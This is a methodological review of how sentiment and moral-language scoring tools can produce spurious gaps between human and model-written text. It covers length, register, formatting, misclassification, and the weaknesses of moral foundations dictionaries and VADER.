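# Style normalization and source-sensitive measurement in comparisons of human and model text

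## How a measuring tool can create a difference between human and model text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now write kinds of advice, arguments and essays that only people used to write. Researchers want to know how the values in this text compare with those in human writing. They ask whether model text is more positive in tone, whether it appeals more often to fairness or harm, and which side of a policy it takes. To find out, they collect text from both sources (a source is the person or model that wrote a text), score it all with the same tool, and compare the averages. The difference between the averages is the source gap.

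The method works only if the tool treats human and model text alike, and often it may not. Measurement is source-sensitive when a score depends on who or what wrote the text, or on the author's stylistic habits, as well as on the construct, the property the researcher wants to measure. One remedy is style normalization, which rewrites the texts or strips out stylistic features so that human and model writing share a style but keep their content. Much of the evidence on source sensitivity and style normalization comes from essay scoring and document retrieval, and whether it applies to measuring values is partly a matter of judgement.

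### The typical study

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) started with 845 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer mental health questions. They put each question to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama three times, with no further instructions, and compared the responses with the therapists' answers. They measured sentiment with VADER, a word list that gives each text one score from negative to positive.

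All three models scored higher than the therapists. The authors call the difference slight, but it was consistent. Their effect size for ChatGPT, a rank correlation of 0.65, means that a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer scores higher than a randomly chosen therapist's answer a little over 80% of the time. By the same calculation, the ChatGPT answer is longer about 98% of the time. The more positive answers were therefore nearly always the longer ones too, and the sentiment comparison did not adjust for length. The models may well be more positive than the therapists, but it is not possible to tell from the scores how much of the gap comes from positivity and how much from the way VADER scores long, polished text.

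Several studies compare moral language and argument in human and model text. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, built a large corpus of human and model responses to moral scenarios. Carrasco-Farre (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, studied the moral and emotional language of persuasive arguments, and *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) summarizes that study's result as models engaging "more deeply with moral language than humans". *AI Argues Differently* (2025) studied ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, and found that model-written replies were more positive in tone and more emotionally intense than human ones. These findings could all be right, but each depends on a procedure that turns text into numbers, and the procedures differ a good deal.

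### Three kinds of scoring tool

A dictionary score comes from counting the words in a text that appear on a fixed list. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the lists that researchers use for "moral foundations", a psychological taxonomy that divides moral concerns into authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. If the list assigns "deceive" to loyalty, each "deceive" in a text adds one to the text's loyalty count.

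A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled and then predicts the labels of new texts. Nguyen and colleagues trained their classifier, Mformer, on 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments.

A language-model rater is a general-purpose language model prompted to label, score or compare texts. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave GPT-4o a moral dilemma, another model's advice about it and a possible action, and asked whether the advice favoured the action. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pieces of advice by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 88. A model had written all 100, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-4o would label advice from people, which researchers would need to know before using it to compare human and model advice.

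### What goes into a score

Whatever the tool, its output for one text can be written as a sum:

score = baseline + *a* × construct + *b* × style + *c* × source + error

Here "style" stands for length, vocabulary, layout and register (the variety of language that belongs to a situation, such as conversation or academic prose). "Source" is 1 for model text and 0 for human text, so *c* is whatever reaction to machine authorship remains after the style terms have done their work. Average the scores over many texts from each source, subtract the human average from the model average, and the baseline disappears. Random error, if it has the same average in both corpora, disappears too. What remains is

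source gap = *a* × (difference in construct) + *b* × (difference in style) + *c*

Only the *a* term is what the study set out to measure. If *b* is large, the tool will show a gap wherever the two sources write differently, even if they express identical values. If the *b* or *c* term offsets a real difference, the measured gap can shrink to zero. The linear form is a simplification, because a tool can also respond more strongly to the construct in one kind of text than in the other, which amounts to a different *a* for each source.

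An experiment on essay scoring shows that the choice of tool can reverse a comparison between human and model text. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained seven scoring tools on human essays only, then used them to score human and ChatGPT essays on the same prompts. BERT, a classifier built on a pretrained language model, gave the ChatGPT essays about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the human essays about 0.68. XGBoost, which used word categories and simple counts such as sentence length, gave the ChatGPT essays about 0.65 and the human essays about 0.72. The analysis controlled for essay length, so a simple tendency to score longer essays higher does not explain the reversal. Both tools scored the same essays, so they cannot both be right about which source wrote better. Essay quality is not a moral value or a sentiment,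 but a study of values that used only one such tool could not detect a reversal like this.

### When errors cancel and when they do not

Every tool makes mistakes, and for a comparison the amount of error matters less than whether it is the same in both corpora.

Suppose a tool sorts texts into moral and non-moral, and the study compares the share of moral texts in each corpus. The hit rate is the proportion of truly moral texts that the tool labels moral. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of non-moral texts that it labels moral by mistake. Then

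observed share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, with a diagnostic test as the measuring tool. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) cites work on misclassification errors going back to 1954. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model raters.

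Suppose a tool has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 in both human and model text. The difference between the two observed shares is then the true difference multiplied by 0.80 − 0.10, or 0.70, so a true gap of ten points is measured as seven. These errors make a real difference look smaller, but they do not create a difference where none exists or reverse its direction.

Now suppose that both corpora truly contain 30% moral texts, but the style of the model text makes the tool more likely to flag a text as moral. In the human corpus, the tool still flags 80% of the moral texts and 10% of the others, so it reports 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 31%. In the model corpus, it flags 90% and 20%, so it reports 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 41%. A researcher would conclude that the model moralizes more than people do, but the ten-point gap comes entirely from the tool's different flagging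 rates.

Seven of the ten points come from the extra false alarms, because 70% of the texts are non-moral and any of them can be wrongly flagged as moral. False alarms matter more when the construct is rarer. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) simulates disease testing and shows that when very few people have the disease, the false-alarm rate accounts for almost all of the difference between the observed and the true share.

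The same unequal rates can also distort comparisons of human and model text in other ways. In the invented cases below, the tool's rates in human text are always 0.80 and 0.10.

| True share, human text | True share, model text | Hit and false-alarm rates in model text | Reported share, human text | Reported share, model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 0.80 and 0.10 | 31% | 38% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.90 and 0.20 | 31% | 41% |
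| 30% | 20% | 0.90 and 0.20 | 31% | 34% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.90 and 0.20 | 31% | 31% |

If 30% of the human texts and 20% of the model texts are moral, the tool labels a larger share of the model texts as moral. If only 16% of the model texts are moral, it labels equal shares of the two corpora that way, and the true gap of fourteen points disappears from the results. When the true shares are equal, the usual quality figures would not look alarming, since the tool labels 87% of the human texts and 83% of the model texts correctly.

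Something close to the sign reversal has happened with real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used language models to mark two other models' answers to exam questions with an answer key. In biology, Gemma 3 was ahead of Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 percentage points, but one rater's raw marks put it behind by 12.7. In mathematics, Gemma was ahead by only 0.3 points, and the same rater put it behind by 4.6. In both subjects the statistical interval around the wrong estimate excluded zero, so an ordinary significance test would have found it significant. These figures concern correct answers from two models, and they are relevant to comparisons of human and model values only because the same mechanism is involved. Fiedler could detect the error because the exam had an answer key, whereas checking a rater's judgments of how moral a text is requires human labels, which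 someone has to collect for both corpora.

An example from communication research is closer to the study of values. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) tested Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, on 448,000 comments from news sites that people had labelled by hand. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it mislabelled comments as toxic more often when the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. An analysis based on its labels found a small negative link between toxicity and the number of likes, which did not appear with the human labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that systematic error can bias a result in any direction, and that the common belief that misclassification can only weaken a finding holds just for random error in the simplest regressions. They also expect systematic error when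 researchers build a classifier in one context and apply it in another, as when a classifier trained only on human writing is applied to a chatbot's output. Of the 48 text-classification studies they reviewed, one reported correcting for such errors.

The condition that all these cases break has a name in psychometrics, measurement invariance: texts with the same level of the construct get the same expected score whatever their source. In the worked example it would mean equal hit rates and equal false-alarm rates in human and model text. It does not require an accurate tool. A mediocre tool that errs equally on both sources satisfies it, and an excellent one may not. (Psychometricians distinguish several levels of invariance and have formal tests for them, which belong with the methods of correction.)

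### What readers meet, and what the texts say

Whether a difference in style is a contaminant at all depends on what the researcher is asking, and studies often leave this unclear.

A researcher may reasonably ask what people encounter when they read model text. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice receives it with a particular length, warmth and layout, all of which may affect the reader. Wang and colleagues addressed this question in the other half of their study by asking 150 members of the public and 23 therapists to rate answers, without mentioning that a model might have written some of them. Both groups generally rated the model answers higher, including on how supportive they were. Cutting the model answers to the length of the therapists' would have spoiled this comparison, because ChatGPT users don't receive the shortened versions.

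Researchers may instead want to compare what the texts say with style held constant. For example, they may ask whether a model gives more weight to fairness than people do or just writes more about everything, including fairness. The model's extra length can distort this comparison, so researchers need to normalize the texts or match them on length. It is a mistake to score the original texts and then draw conclusions about the model's values as though style had been held constant.

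Aharoni and colleagues had people judge ten pairs of answers to moral questions, each with one answer from a university undergraduate and one from ChatGPT-4. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's apparent advantage to how the answers were written. If the reply is right, the ratings are still good evidence of how readers respond to ChatGPT's answers, but much weaker evidence that its moral reasoning is better than an undergraduate's.

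The measuring tool must be accurate even when a comparison leaves style in. If VADER scores a long answer as more positive than readers find it, the score is also wrong for a comparison of the texts as readers encounter them. Checking the tool against human readers' labels in both corpora would address this problem, but rewriting the texts would not. Measurement invariance matters for both comparisons, although only the one that holds style constant needs normalization.

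What counts as style is also not always obvious. Wang and colleagues found more hedges, such as "it depends", in the models' answers. A hedge might be only a matter of style in a study of sentiment, but it may be the whole answer in a study of support for a policy. In that case, a rewriting step that removes the hedge changes the stance the step was supposed to preserve. Warm wording raises the same difficulty in studies of sentiment, because it is arguably part of the construct. Researchers have to decide which features belong to the construct before normalizing anything, and two careful researchers could decide differently.

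## Length, register and formatting in model-written text

The *b* term in the equation above matters only if people and models write differently. They do, and linguists have measured the difference in some detail, mostly with a method the corpus linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988.

### Biber's method

The method begins with a program that labels each word in a text with its part of speech. It then counts 67 features, most of them grammatical, including past-tense verbs, first-person pronouns, passives, and softening words such as "barely" and "nearly". Most counts become rates per 1,000 words so that longer texts don't score higher just because of their length. Vocabulary measures are harder to correct for length. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls as a text grows because common words recur. *Analyzing Students' Statistics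 Writing* (2026) left it out for this reason.

Some linguistic features vary together across texts. Fiction has many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while legal contracts have few of either. Biber used factor analysis to find such clusters in texts from 23 registers and arrived at six dimensions. The first runs from informational prose to involved prose, which has shorter words, more second-person pronouns and more verbs such as "assume" and "believe". The second runs from non-narrative to narrative. The other four cover explicit reference, overt persuasion, abstractness and signs of composing on the spot. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature rates.

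Two of these dimensions are close to what value researchers study, because people state opinions with verbs like "believe" and argue for them in overtly persuasive language. A model that writes in a less involved style will use fewer of those verbs, whatever opinions its text expresses.

### Asking models to continue human texts

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) kept topic and genre constant by having models continue texts that people had started. They collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, speech and film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the output with the original second passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3. After the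 researchers removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained.

GPT-4o differed most on features that pack information into nouns and phrases:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to human text |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Citing the cost, she refused" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he apologized matters" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization, a noun made from a verb or adjective | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
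| Phrasal coordination | "warm and supportive" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The claim was denied" | about half |

The four instruction-tuned models used participial clauses roughly 2 to 5 times as often as human writers did, and nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often. Instruction tuning further trains a model to answer questions and carry out requests, whereas a base model, which hasn't had this training, continues whatever text it receives. Unlike their tuned versions, the two base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. Model size made little difference. A linear classifier was generally more than 90% accurate at telling human passages from those of a single tuned model, but only about 75% accurate for the base models.

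Much of the style difference seems to come from tuning. This is a problem for anyone who compares a base model with its tuned version to find out how tuning changed its values, because the two versions also differ in style.

The tuned models differ in style, though. Both GPT-4o models used softening words more often than people did, and all the Llama versions used them less often. *“It is important to consult” a linguist*, a study of medical and financial advice, cites earlier research in which model text contained more passives than human text, the reverse of the GPT-4o result.

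Vocabulary also differed. GPT-4o used "tapestry" in 23% of its outputs, at 155 times the human rate, and GPT-4o Mini overused "vibrant", which a sentiment dictionary may well count as positive. The tuned models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people. It is less clear whether models have a poorer vocabulary overall. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that people use more distinct words and more varied phrases than models, but *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes an earlier study that found human text less varied in vocabulary than model text, though more varied in grammar.

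### How large is the shift?

People don't keep a constant style from one passage to the next either. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, built this into their measure. They used a similar continuation design with 16 models, in English and Czech, and calculated for each of Biber's dimensions

benchmark score = average (human second passage − model passage) ÷ standard error of (human second passage − human first passage)

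They then combined the scores into one number per model, the square root of the sum of their squares. The unit is the standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a score of 40 means that chance is a very poor explanation for the shift. It does not mean that the model's passage is 40 times as far from the human one as two human passages are from each other.

In English, most models shifted towards informational prose, explicit reference and less abstract language, but reproduced the narrative dimension fairly well. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall, with a shift about as large as the one between the two human passages. Czech was much harder for the models. The best Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, only slightly better than the worst English scores.

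Milička and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5's chat version with its text-completion version. Scores on the first two dimensions shifted mainly in fiction, while those for press and academic texts changed little. When they gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style under a short prompt. Researchers who collect answers through an API without that system prompt may therefore be studying a different style from the one ChatGPT's users see.

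### When the model gets only a description

A continuation prompt gives the model 500 words of human writing whose style it can copy, but few chatbot users provide such a sample. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) instead prompted models with a description of the situation. For a conversation, the prompt gave the speakers' ages, occupations and relationship, along with the topics. For a news story, it gave a one-sentence summary. Seven open instruction-tuned models wrote in five registers. The researchers cut all texts, human and model, to between 400 and 440 words so that length could not affect the result.

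One study measured the distance between human and model text with a statistic that is zero only if all 67 measured features have the same joint distribution in both. The baseline was the same distance between random samples of human text. In every register, every model's text was farther from the human text than the human samples were from one another. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually reduced the distance only a little. The models' ranking by distance changed with the register, and larger models were not reliably closer to human text.

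Nieth and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the sources using only the Biber features. They report the ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen model text a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing would give a value of 0.5.

| Register | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | 0.999 |
| BBC news | 0.992 |
| Introductions to academic papers | 0.989 |
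| wikiHow instructions | 0.981 |
| Short stories | 0.970 |
| All five together | 0.949 |

The figure for conversation probably overstates the effect of machine authorship, because the human texts are transcripts of real talk while the model texts are invented scripts. A classifier could probably also distinguish transcripts from dialogue written by a human playwright.

The lower figure for all five together suggests that the signs of machine writing vary with register. The models were less involved than people in conversation, and all but one model family were more narrative than people in academic introductions. Some habits held almost everywhere, including longer words, more adjectives before nouns and fewer past-tense verbs. A style correction estimated on news stories may still fail on advice or conversation.

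Reinhart and colleagues found a similar limit. Their classifiers transferred well between two broad corpora of English, but accuracy dropped sharply on scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5. The difference between human and model text can also be slight in scientific writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.65 for a regression that used linguistic features to distinguish human-written from model-modified text.

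### Are newer models closer to human style?

The gap shows little sign of closing so far. Milička and colleagues concluded that newer models do not necessarily imitate human style better than older ones. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a language model contained about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. Models asked to make minimal edits to an existing essay still cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, while people revising essays changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5% in most cases. Explicit imitation doesn't remove the differences either. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, but the reviews still clustered by model.

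A new model version can also change the style gap without closing it. Reinhart's annotated bibliography, *llm style*, describes a 2026 study by Mansfield and colleagues that used a trained classifier to compare emotional language in human and model text. GPT-4o's text expressed more approval and admiration than human text, whereas GPT-5's text was emotionally flat. If that is right, a sentiment comparison based on GPT-4o provides little evidence about GPT-5. However, style may have affected the classifier's results.

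Generations of models are hard to compare because training methods change too. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compares older base models with newer instruction-tuned ones, so a difference between the two groups could come from either age or tuning. Training on the right examples seems to reduce differences in style. According to the same bibliography, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained models further on a collection of tweets and found that the differences in Biber features shrank dramatically.

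### Same author, different brief

The studies above compare human and model writers. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, instead gave the same models different briefs. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, wrote Russian articles on 45 tasks, each under three briefs: a neutral one, a strict editorial one, and one that told the model to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko used four tools to measure how machine-like the articles were: a stylistic index with fixed weights, a trained classifier, a measure of how predictable the text was to another language model, and a language-model rater.

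The strict brief raised the index by 3.3 points out of 100 compared with the neutral brief. In a subset of the articles, it also raised the classifier's estimated probability of machine authorship by about 5 percentage points. The other two tools showed no clear change. Models wrote every article in this comparison, so the shift has to come from the brief. A study that compares casual forum posts with model answers written to detailed instructions will include the same kind of effect in its measured difference between human and model text.

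Under the brief against machine features, three tools scored the articles as less machine-like than under the neutral brief, but the language-model rater scored them as more machine-like. The formatting component of the index fell by 3.4 points, while the rest rose by 1.7. The models had evidently changed their layout, but their wording had become slightly more machine-like by the index's measure.

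These effects are small, and they concern machine-likeness in Russian text, not values. Kirichenko also varied how strict the brief was, which is not quite the same as formality. The human texts in the corpus can't isolate the effect of formality either, because all the formal ones are scientific papers. The trained classifier wrongly flagged a median of 6.6% of those papers as machine-written, compared with 3.8% of human texts overall, but either formality or scientific genre could explain the difference.

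### Length and formatting

The parallel corpora are of little use for studying natural length, because the researchers fixed it in the prompt or by cutting. When the prompt leaves length open, models often write more than people, as ChatGPT did in the therapy study by Wang and colleagues. *llm style* lists a 2024 study by Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura in which ChatGPT's essays had more words than those of students learning English. It also notes that students' answers in an online course suddenly grew longer around March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Some of those answers may be partly machine-written, and the same may be true of texts in other recent "human" corpora.

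A length instruction can remove the length gap between human and model text. Kirichenko asked the models for 1,200 to 1,800 words and kept only human texts of at least 700. A classifier that used length alone then had a median AUC of 0.44, no better than guessing. The direction of the gap can also depend on the human source, because a 500-word model answer is longer than most forum comments and shorter than most magazine features. The gap therefore depends partly on the researcher's choices, and the researcher can match lengths in the design or afterwards.

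Formatting separated human from model text far better in the same corpus. Four formatting measures gave a median AUC of 0.98, nearly as high as the 0.997 for the full set of 22 style features. But the name of the website or model service that supplied a text gave 1.00, because no supplier provided both human and model texts. The models' apparently heavier use of headings and bold type may therefore be partly due to how Kirichenko collected the files.

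The way a researcher processes a model's formatting can greatly change how classifiers score the text. One model-written article had 76 bold fragments, and connected prose made up only 5,540 of its 14,485 characters. Removing the bold markers left the extracted full text unchanged but caused the software to treat some former headings as prose. The estimated probability of machine authorship then fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six classifiers that Kirichenko could apply. Punctuation mattered much less. Replacing em dashes in a test set of 60 texts changed none of the classifiers' decisions.

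Value studies also have to decide whether to keep headings. When a model uses headings such as "Why fairness matters", a dictionary-based count includes that use of "fairness" only if the researcher keeps them.

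## Dictionary scores for sentiment and moral language

Dictionary scores are easy to compute and transparent, and Nguyen and colleagues describe word counting as the most popular automatic way to detect moral language. But the method ignores most grammar and context, and a text can match more words just because it is longer or more formal, as model text often is.

### Moral foundations theory and its dictionaries

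The main moral dictionaries come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. According to the theory, moral judgements start from quick intuitions rather than careful reasoning. These intuitions fall into a few kinds, called foundations, which evolved in response to recurring problems such as caring for children or avoiding disease. Every culture has these foundations but develops them differently.

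| Foundation | Opposing vice | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Protecting others from suffering |
| Fairness | Cheating | Equal treatment and just reward |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Standing by one's group |
| Authority | Subversion | Respect for leaders and traditions |
| Sanctity | Degradation | Keeping the body and sacred things pure |

Newer work splits fairness into equality and proportionality, but Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025) note in *Moral reckoning* that none of the dictionaries they tested makes this distinction.

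The original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) dates from 2009. Its creators chose the words themselves, with the help of thesauruses, to compare sermons from liberal and conservative churches in the United States. Many entries are stems, so "venerat-" matches both "venerated" and "veneration", and each match adds to the authority count. People who didn't know where a passage came from then checked the matched words in context. The dictionary's creators also tried it on speeches from party conventions, where it failed to pick out distinctive moral content. Rehbein and colleagues say that later users have mostly ignored that result and treated the MFD as a validated tool for any kind of text.

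The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 (MFD 2.0), from 2019, has about 2,100 words. Researchers built it by starting with typical words for each moral foundation, using software to find words that occur in similar contexts, and deciding by hand which to keep.

The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), from 2021, relies on crowd workers instead of experts. Each worker looked for one foundation in news articles and highlighted the passages that expressed it. A word's weight for a foundation is the fraction of times that workers looking for that foundation highlighted the word when they saw it. "Suffer" has a care weight of 0.32. Each of the dictionary's 3,270 words has five weights, one per foundation.

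Nguyen and colleagues found that the MFD and MFD 2.0 share only 281 words, and that almost 90% of the eMFD's words are in neither.

### From matched words to a score

With the MFD and MFD 2.0, each match adds one to a foundation's count. The software usually looks up a word's base form too ("refuse" for "refuses"). Some words add to two counts. For example, the MFD lists "exploit" under both care and sanctity, so a total over all five foundations counts it twice.

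Researchers may then use the raw count as the score, divide it by the number of words in the text, or record only whether there was at least one match. Rehbein and colleagues also tested a method that divides the number of matches for one foundation by the number for all five. The table applies all four methods to the care foundation in three invented texts.

| Care score | 100 words: 2 care matches, 2 others | 300 words: 6 care matches, 6 others | 300 words: 6 care matches, 12 others |
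|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Count per word | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of moral matches | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| At least one match | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a text is three times as long, its raw count of care words triples even when their density doesn't change. Care words' share of all moral matches falls when a writer mentions other foundations more often, so model text could get a lower care score than human text just because it also contains fairness words.

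The eMFD's standard care score, by contrast, is the average care weight of all the matched words in a text. If a text matches "suffer", with a care weight of 0.32, and one other word with a weight of 0.10, its care score is 0.21, whether the text has 20 words or 2,000. The score measures how closely the matched words relate to care on average, but not how much moral language the text contains.

Nguyen and colleagues counted the words that matched each dictionary in 6,800 posts about family from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The correlation between the number of matches and the post's length was 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. At 0.98, the number of matches is practically a measure of length, which makes sense given that the eMFD includes words like "pocket", "objects" and "income". When they divided the number of matches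 by the post's length, the strong correlations disappeared. Weaker ones apparently remained, since the paper describes all the coefficients as statistically significant. In a sample this large, however, a correlation of about 0.08 meets its threshold.

### What dividing by length does not fix

Division can't help a researcher who only records whether a foundation is present. Suppose each word has a 0.5% chance of matching the fairness list, regardless of who wrote it. If matches are independent, the chance of at least one match in a text of *n* words is

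1 − 0.995ⁿ

If fairness words make up 0.5% of the words in both sources and occur independently, a 50-word text has a 22% chance of containing at least one, and a 250-word text has a 71% chance. A score that records only whether a fairness word appears would therefore make 50-word human forum comments and 250-word model answers look very different on fairness, although both sources use fairness words at the same rate.

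Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which MFD 2.0 detects authority in a post of about 140 words. The post is about a sister with a drug addiction who refuses to let anyone help her, and "refuses" is the only match. If each word had a 0.5% chance of matching, about half of all posts that long would have at least one match.

Sentence length causes the same problem. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, reproduced a study by Bos and Minihold that recorded MFD scores only as present or not present. Longer sentences are more likely to contain a match, so a source that writes longer sentences will appear to use more moral language on such a measure, even if its texts are not longer overall.

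Dividing by length keeps the average rate comparable, but short texts give much noisier rates. With a 0.5% match rate, a 50-word text scores zero 78% of the time and at least 2% otherwise, because a single match is 2% of its words. The standard deviation is about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.45 points for 250-word texts. This noise matters when researchers rank texts or use a cut-off. If they call a text "highly moral" when more than 1.5% of its words match, a 50-word text needs only one match, and 22% of these texts pass. A 250-word text needs four matches, and only about 4% pass. The cut-off therefore makes shorter texts look more moral even though the underlying rate is the same, which is the opposite of the presence measure's bias toward longer texts.

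The way researchers count words for the denominator can also create a gap. Some software first removes stop words, which are common words such as "the", "of" and most pronouns. Rehbein and colleagues warn that the choice of stop-word list can change the results. The change may differ between human and model text, because people tend to use more pronouns. If a human text and a model text each have 200 words and six matches, both have a rate of 3%. If removing stop words leaves 90 words in the human text and 110 in the model text, the rates become 6.7% and 5.5%.

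Even a perfectly measured rate may not be what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a person writes 50 words of advice with one fairness word, and a model makes the same point with the same word but adds 200 words about how to fill in a form. The model's rate is a fifth of the person's, although both appealed to fairness once. Researchers should use the count to compare how often each source raises fairness and the rate to compare how much of the text is about fairness.

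### AFINN and VADER

Sentiment dictionaries have similar problems with length. AFINN gives each listed word a whole-number value from −5 to 5, and a text's score is the sum of these values. If two texts are equally positive per word but one is five times as long, its score is five times as high. Dividing by the number of words corrects this. A score near zero is still ambiguous because positive and negative words can cancel out, so an argument full of strongly positive and strongly negative words can get the same score as one with no emotional words.

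VADER, the tool Wang and colleagues used to compare therapists with chatbots, also adds up word values, which run from −4 to 4. It adjusts some of them for context, for example by reversing and weakening "good" after "not". It then converts the sum, *x*, into a compound score between −1 and 1:

compound score = *x* / √(*x*² + 15)

The limited range can give the impression that the score has already been corrected for length, but the formula contains no word count.

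| Text | Sum of word values | Sum per word | Compound score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 2 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 250 words, equally positive per word | 10 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 250 words, twice as positive per word | 20 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 500 words, barely positive | 5 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Lengthening a text from 50 words to 250 raises its VADER score by 0.47, while doubling the positivity of the 250-word text raises it by only 0.05. VADER can therefore exaggerate the difference in sentiment between a short text and a long one, and almost hide the difference between two long texts. Greater length moves both positive and negative scores further from zero, so a long text that is slightly negative can score as strongly negative.

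Dividing the compound score by length makes the comparison worse. The first two texts have the same positivity per word, but 0.46 divided by 50 is about 0.009, and 0.93 divided by 250 is about 0.004, so the shorter text now looks more than twice as positive. Researchers need to divide the sum by length before VADER converts it to a compound score, or average the scores of individual sentences, though that average still depends on sentence length.

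Clayton Hutto and Eric Gilbert published VADER in 2014 as a tool for social media text, and it has rules for the ways people show emphasis online. "The food was good" scores 0.44. Writing "GOOD" in capitals raises the score to 0.56, and ending the original sentence with three exclamation marks raises it to 0.58. VADER also replaces each emoji with a short verbal description and scores the words in it, so a smiling face can add a positive word to the text. It has no rule for bold type. If people emphasize a word with capitals and a model emphasizes it with bold, VADER will count only the human emphasis. A model that puts cheerful emoji in its headings may also get a more positive score because of that formatting.

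### Matches without moral content, and moral content without matches

Formal prose uses many words that also have a moral sense. The Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) lists "joint" under loyalty, "balance" under fairness and "benefit" under care. The sentence "A joint account can balance the benefits for both partners" therefore raises the scores for all three foundations, although it is only about banking.

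Rehbein and colleagues found many such errors in German party manifestos that they had translated into English. The MFD gave the Green Party high authority scores because its manifesto used words such as "legal", "authorities" and "position". One of the sentences that raised the score was about non-profit journalism's need for legal certainty. "Sickness" raised the sanctity score of passages about sick leave for artists, and "fighting" raised the care score of a promise to fight the causes of flight. Chatbot advice could easily have the same problem, since it often discusses legal, medical and workplace matters in formal language.

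The dictionaries also miss much of the moral content that readers notice. In Rehbein and colleagues' study, only about 20% of the passages that coders marked as moral named an abstract value, such as freedom or justice. Most described an action or a goal, often in words that no moral dictionary lists. "Persecution due to sexual orientation", for example, added nothing to any dictionary's fairness score. If a model writes "this raises questions of fairness" where a person writes "they paid her half what he got", only the model's sentence counts toward the fairness score. Such differences could well be common, because instruction-tuned models use many abstract nouns, but this needs testing on human and model texts about the same events.

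Even a word with a clear moral sense may not express the author's own view. Rehbein and colleagues quote a conservative politician who mentions that the Greens had called for "fair digital markets". The word "fair" counts towards the speaker's fairness score, although the Greens made the demand. Chatbots often begin by restating the user's complaint, which can add moral words in the same way. Two writers may also mean different things by the same word. Kraft and Klemmensen, in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, found that liberal and conservative politicians attach different meanings to the same moral terms.

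### Comparing dictionary scores with human coding

To see how much these errors affect whole documents, Rehbein and colleagues had people code six parties' manifestos on immigration, culture and the media. Two trained coders marked every passage that presented something as morally good or bad. Four coders then assigned foundations to the passages, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three coders chose. For each party and topic, the researchers compared the resulting scores with those from the MFD, MFD 2.0, the eMFD, and the English and German versions of a dictionary designed for political text.

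Scores based on the two coders' passages agreed closely, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.98. No dictionary correlated significantly with the human scores on all four foundations the coders found. The English political dictionary came closest, with three. When the researchers divided by the number of moral matches instead of document length, hardly any significant correlations remained.

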